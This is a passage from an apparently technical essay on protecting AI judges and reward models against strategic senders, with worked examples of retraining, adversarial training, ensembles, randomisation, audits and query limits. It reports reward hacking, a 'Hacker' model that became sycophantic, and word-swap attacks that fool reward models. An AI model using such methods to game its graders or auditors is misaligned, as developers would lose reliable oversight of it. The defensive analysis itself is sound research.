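She could refit the weight to the new data. A regression of q on x gives a slope of 1 / (1 + w²), so repeated refitting would move her weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually to 0.68, where the slope equals the weight that produced the data. Her error there is 0.32, but the lowest possible error is 0.29, at a weight of 0.59. Frankel and Kartik use similar illustrative weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, and prove that the best weight is lower than the weight at which refitting settles, whenever that settling weight is unique and positive.

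A weight of 0.68 fits the current data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. To find the best weight, the designer has to know how much gaming ability varies compared with quality and how strongly senders respond to the weight. The model also assumes that gaming is pure waste and that the rule is linear.

The lower weight of 0.59 is hard to defend once it is in use, because a regression on current data then gives a slope of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage in a competitive market. A developer who compares judges on recent submissions is similarly tempted to raise the weight. Raising it to 0.74 would reduce the error on those submissions from 0.29 to 0.26, but the error would rise to 0.37 once the senders responded to the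 new weight.

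## Retraining and protecting a judge in use

Developers can periodically retrain a judge on the messages that senders currently send. Each update refits the judge's rule f to the current signalling scheme, and the judge is then a fixed receiver until the next update. Whether retraining restores the equilibrium that economists expect with a Bayesian receiver depends on whether senders in different states still send different messages.

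### Retraining on silence

In the earlier example, sellers can prove their quality at no cost and the judge scores silence at 0.5. The developer then retrains the judge on the true quality of the products whose sellers stayed silent, and it learns to score silence at their average, 0.25. Sellers with quality between 0.25 and 0.5 now score higher by disclosing, so the next update lowers the score for silence to 0.125.

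| Updates so far | Score for silence | Silent sellers | Average overrating across all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 6.3% | 0.002 |

Each update halves the judge's score for silence and divides the average error by four. Unraveling therefore returns gradually, even though the judge never reasons about why a seller might say nothing.

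The process slows if the developer keeps the old training data. If she mixes the new silent cases with an equal number of old ones, whose average quality was 0.5, the first update lowers the score only to 0.375. She also has fewer silent cases to learn from with each update. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 are silent at first but only about 31 are after four updates.

If a quarter of sellers have no evidence to show, retraining converges sooner. The score for silence falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.334, almost exactly the rational buyer's estimate of 1/3.

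### Retraining on free claims

The prosecutor who writes "guilty" about everyone gives the developer much less information to work with. When she retrains the stale model on his reports, it learns that 30% of the defendants he calls guilty are guilty. Its estimated probability of guilt after a "guilty" report drops from 0.79 to 0.3, so it stops convicting. Accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, and the calibration gap falls from 0.49 to zero.

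Retraining on the prosecutor's reports cannot restore the 90% accuracy the judge had when the honest investigators wrote them. Every defendant now has the same report, so the reports cannot be used to distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Retraining can restore calibration without restoring information, although it restored both in the sellers' market because a seller of poor quality cannot produce proof of good quality.

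A judge may also need many updates to become calibrated again if the sender has many wordings to choose from. Suppose a judge overrates 200 wordings by enough to convict, and each update corrects only the wording the prosecutor has been using. If the prosecutor switches to another of these wordings after every update, the judge needs 200 updates. A judge that generalises each correction to similar wordings needs fewer.

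*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated retraining of reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a gold-standard reward model for comparison. Reward hacking shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some hacking always remained. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

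Retraining also changes what a patient sender should do. If the prosecutor always writes "guilty", he convicts everyone until the first update and nobody afterwards. If he instead flags all the guilty and just under 3/7 of the innocent, the retrained model's estimate stays just above 0.5 and he keeps convicting almost 60% of defendants. Over three periods of 100 defendants each, with an update after each period, the first scheme yields 100 convictions in total and the second about 180. Being able to stick to one scheme is valuable to him again, and the 60% ceiling applies in the long run.

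### Algorithms that learn the rational response

Cho and Libgober study the general case, in which the sender chooses one scheme and keeps it. An algorithm chooses the receivers' actions and refits its rule as the record of past messages and payoffs grows. If the algorithm eventually finds the rational response to whatever scheme the sender chose, the sender's best long-run choice is the one he would have made with a Bayesian receiver. This result doesn't require the algorithm to know what the sender wants.

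The method is adaptive boosting, which fits a simple rule, gives more importance to the messages that rule got wrong, fits another, and then takes a weighted vote of the rules. Suppose that under a seller's scheme, buying is right at a low or a high price but not at a middle one. Any rule with a single price threshold gets at least one of the three prices wrong. The algorithm weights each rule's vote by ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the rule's error rate given the current importance of the prices.

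| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | Buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| First rule, weight 0.35 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Second rule, weight 0.55 | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Third rule, weight 0.80 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| Weighted vote | Buy (+0.09) | Don't buy (−1.01) | Buy (+0.60) |

Three threshold rules that each make a mistake combine into a rule that makes none. Cho and Libgober show that if a developer only ever refitted the best single threshold, the sender could get arbitrarily close to the outcome he likes best. Allowing two thresholds would not solve the problem, because the sender could switch to a scheme that requires three.

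The result depends on several conditions:

- The simple rules must beat random guessing by some fixed margin, however the algorithm weights the messages. Cho and Libgober prove that single thresholds do.
- After each message, one action must be strictly better than the others.
- For each message, the algorithm must learn which action would have paid more on average, including actions it did not take.
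- The number of different messages must be finite.
- Errors in the inferred right responses must die out as data accumulate.

The prosecutor's best test breaks the second condition because it leaves the judge indifferent. A developer who retrains on 600 "guilty" reports estimates the share of guilty defendants with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the prosecutor needs a margin. Aiming for a true share of 54% will usually keep the estimate above the threshold, but it lowers the conviction rate to 55.6%.

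The other conditions are harder to meet with written answers. A developer has to check some of the rejected answers to learn whether the judge should have accepted them. If the people who supply the labels are swayed by the same arguments as the judge, more data won't eliminate the errors. A sender can also reword every message, and Cho and Libgober acknowledge that learning slows as the sender uses more messages. They suggest treating similar messages as one, or giving a default response to messages that rarely occur. For text, the developer would have to decide which differences in wording to ignore.

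### Adversarial training

Rather than wait for senders to find a weakness, developers can search for it themselves and train the judge on what they find. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, add a penalty to the usual loss whenever an altered response y′ scores higher than the original y:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

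With w = 1, a rise of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss and a fall adds nothing. The combined method uses several kinds of alteration and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the model.

Researchers tested a small reward model on 100 requests, each with one good response and three bad ones. An attack edited a bad response, kept the edits that raised its score, and succeeded if the edited response outscored the good one. A search could try 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, about 131,000 in all. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted any rise in score as a success.

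| | No adversarial training | Trained on gradient-guided swaps only | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling and word edits | 93.3% | 73.7% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-looking swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | 63.3 | 63.2 | 62.9 |

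Combined training made attacks harder and reduced accuracy only slightly. Natural-looking swaps took more steps but still succeeded almost every time, and a sender needs only the judge's scores to find them. Protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to another. In a model that ranks search results, for instance, training on inserted text slightly raised the success rate of word swaps.

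*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate the adversarial responses, and likewise reports more robust judges and better policies. It also finds that older attacks on text classifiers usually fail against reward models, which seems to conflict with the table. The size of the search probably explains much of the difference, because Tamber and colleagues found that models look more robust than they are when the attacker searches only a little.

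Using adversarially trained reward models to train policies gave a modest benefit. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their responses. It preferred the policy trained against the adversarially trained model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a larger penalty for moving away from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. A reward model with stronger adversarial training did about as well, although it predicted ordinary preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward model. Gemini is itself a learned judge, so the comparison can't rule out weaknesses that it shares with the reward models.

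*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector. One model, the Hacker, searches for flaws in a frozen reward model, while another, the Auditor, learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, but exploits also spread across domains. For example, a Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being directly rewarded for it. Once developers freeze the Auditor and let its output affect the reward, the reward model and the Auditor together form a new fixed receiver that a policy can search for flaws.

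### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several judges, or takes the lowest, so a message has to exploit many of them at once. In the earlier example, the sender picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 messages, and true quality and each judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A single judge overrates the chosen message by about 2.3, while the average of four judges with independent errors overrates it by 0.7. But if half of the variance in each judge's errors is common to all of them, four judges still overrate it by 1.6, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 1.3.

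Judges trained on the same preference data, or built from the same language model, probably share many errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that ensembles slowed reward hacking in earlier experiments but did not prevent it.

### Picking a judge at random

Randomising doesn't improve accuracy when senders don't respond to the rule, as *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) notes, but it can help when they do. Suppose two judges accept every right answer, and each also accepts wrong answers with a particular wording. No answer can use both wordings. Acceptance is worth 1 to the sender, and rewording an answer reduces his payoff by 0.6. If he knows which judge he faces, he gains 0.4 by rewording, so every wrong answer passes. If the developer picks a judge at random after the sender submits, rewording works only half the time and loses him 0.1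 on average, so he doesn't reword and the judges reject every wrong answer. If rewording reduces his payoff by only 0.2, he targets one judge and half of the wrong answers pass.

Geary and Gouk (2025) state a general version in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. If the best single classifier still makes errors, and two equally good classifiers have no best response in common, then some random mixture does strictly better. The best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because a mixture can put all its weight on one classifier.

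Their proof assumes that the senders' best response to a classifier is the one that causes it the most errors. This assumption fails when honest senders have to adapt too. Suppose 70 answers in 100 are right, and each of two judges accepts only answers in its own format, which any sender can adopt at a cost of 0.6. If senders know which judge they face, they all adopt its format, so it accepts everything and makes 30 errors. If each judge is equally likely to be used, neither format is worth adopting, so the judges reject everything and make 70 errors. Uneven odds don't bring the expected errors below 30 either.

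In the first example, the developer could also have accepted only answers that both judges accept. No wording of a wrong answer persuades both, so this rule rejects every wrong answer even if rewording takes no effort. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove something similar in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, for an adversary who tries to cause errors rather than gain acceptance. A random mixture can beat each of the classifiers it draws from, but for any randomised classifier with two outputs, some deterministic classifier outside the mixture does better. When cheating takes effort or money, randomising can still be the best rule available, as with the emissions regulator who approved 80% of the vehicles that reached her mark.

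With three or more outputs, randomising can help even against an adversary who only wants errors. Suppose a judge must grade three answers that each deserve a different grade, and a sender can make any two of them look identical, but not all three. A deterministic judge must give both answers in an identical-looking pair the same grade, so it can be reliably right about only one of the three answers. If the judge instead picks at random between the two possible grades, it grades each answer correctly half the time. This three-way conflict cannot arise with only two grades. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and Pydi) also constructs multiclass problems where randomising greatly reduces the best achievable error, and identifies three conditions necessary for this to happen.

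Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, reported that their randomised image classifier kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, cited several works that found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

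Randomising has two further weaknesses in a learned judge. A sender who may resubmit gets a new draw each time, so an answer with a 50% chance of acceptance has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A policy in training maximises its average reward, so choosing a judge at random for each response gives it the same objective as averaging the judges' scores. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a way to give the same input the same verdict every time. The developer draws the random noise in advance and reuses it for every input. With enough draws, the resulting classifier is nearly as robust as the randomised one.

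### Limiting queries and precision

A developer can slow a search by capping the number of trial messages or by returning a verdict instead of an exact score. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes how Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied commercial models using only the models' answers. If a logistic model has 100 inputs and returns its exact confidence, 101 queries are enough to solve for all its parameters. Without the confidence values, the researchers could still copy more than 99% of the models they targeted, using up to 100 times as many queries.

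An attacker who uses a surrogate needs even fewer queries. In another experiment from the survey, researchers trained a copy of an online image classifier using only its labels. The original misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples built on the copy. These attacks date from 2016 and 2017 and involved much simpler models than today's judges, so the figures show only that query limits can fail.

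Rounding a judge's scores hides little from the sender if the judge samples them. Suppose the judge gives a response 6 in 70% of trials and 7 in the rest. After 100 trials, the sender can estimate the average, 6.3, to within about 0.05. During training, a developer cannot limit queries much, because the policy needs a reward for every response.

### Keeping a judge out of the sender's reach

Developers audit a sample of results with an independent judge, which is not used in training and which the sender cannot query. Exploits that work on the first judge can still work on the independent one, as they did on GPT-4.1 in the reasoning-judge experiment.

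An auditor also becomes less independent as developers use its scores to choose policies, because this favors policies that the auditor overrates. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies of equal quality and releases the one with the highest audit score. If the auditor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

Penalties make an audit a stronger deterrent. If a wrong answer gains the sender 1 when it passes, and the developer audits 5% of answers, cheating loses on average once the penalty for each wrong answer she catches exceeds 19. False claims in the courtroom example carried no such penalty. But the penalty becomes part of the reward that trains the policy. At the same audit rate, a training run with 1,000 responses at each of 1,200 steps would include 60,000 audits, and the policy could learn the auditor's weaknesses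 from them too. Penalties are therefore safest when the audit establishes the truth, for example by running a program or having an expert work through the problem.

### Withholding the justification and checking evidence

If justifications make a judge too lenient, the developer can show it only the answer. In JUPE, a benchmark of image questions, this would raise the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 for right ones, compared with plain justifications. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, removing justifications helps when more than about 46% of the answers are wrong. Most of the benchmark's warnings and instructions had a smaller effect or worked on only some judges. Removing the justification isn't possible when the answer is itself an explanation, and it doesn't address any persuasion in the answer.

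When the judge can check the evidence, the sender is like the sellers, who could hide facts but not forge them. Such evidence can include tests for a program, steps in a calculation and sources that the judge looks up. The receiver in Mahmud and colleagues' game was most accurate with this kind of evidence.

The sender can still select what he shows, so the developer should decide what the judge checks. Suppose a wrong answer has 20 steps and one of them is false. If the sender chooses five steps for the judge to check, he will leave out the false one. If the judge picks five at random, it finds the false step a quarter of the time. If it picks ten, it finds the false step half the time.

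### What honest senders lose

Each protection makes some honest senders worse off. The table uses the examples above. For the two rules with several judges, it assumes that each judge independently rejects 12.6% of right answers, JUPE's average with plain justifications.

| Protection | Cost to honest senders |
|---|---|
| Retraining on silence | Sellers who have no evidence score 0.33, although their average quality is 0.5 |
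| Retraining on free claims | Honest reports no longer affect the verdict |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy falls by 0.4 points in the reward-model test |
| Requiring two judges to accept | Rejection of right answers rises from 12.6% to 23.6% |
| Choosing one of two judges at random | Two different judges disagree about 22% of right answers |
| Limiting queries or hiding the rule | Honest senders find it harder to learn what the judge requires |
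| Auditing 5% with a penalty of 19 | If the auditor wrongly faults 10% of right answers, an accepted right answer loses a tenth of its value |
| Withholding justifications | Rejection of right answers rises from 12.6% to 23.3% |
| Requiring checkable evidence | Senders with good answers but no proof fail, and the others pay to produce it |

Secrecy can hurt the developer too. Geary and Gouk describe 2021 work by Ghalme and colleagues on the "price of opacity", the accuracy a classifier loses when people have to guess its rule instead of reading it. The loss is considerable under certain assumptions.

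Retraining can make a judge ignore honest reports along with dishonest ones if too few senders are honest. Suppose the judge cannot tell who wrote a report, and prosecutors who always write "guilty" produce a share p of the reports while honest investigators write the rest. A judge that convicts on "guilty" is right in 90 − 60p cases out of 100, and one that acquits everyone is right in 70. The retrained judge therefore uses the reports until p exceeds one third. At p = 0.4, it ignores every report, although honest investigators wrote 60% of them. If the developer can reliably separate the two sources, the judge can keep using the investigators' reports, with 90% accuracy on their cases, and disregard only the prosecutors'.
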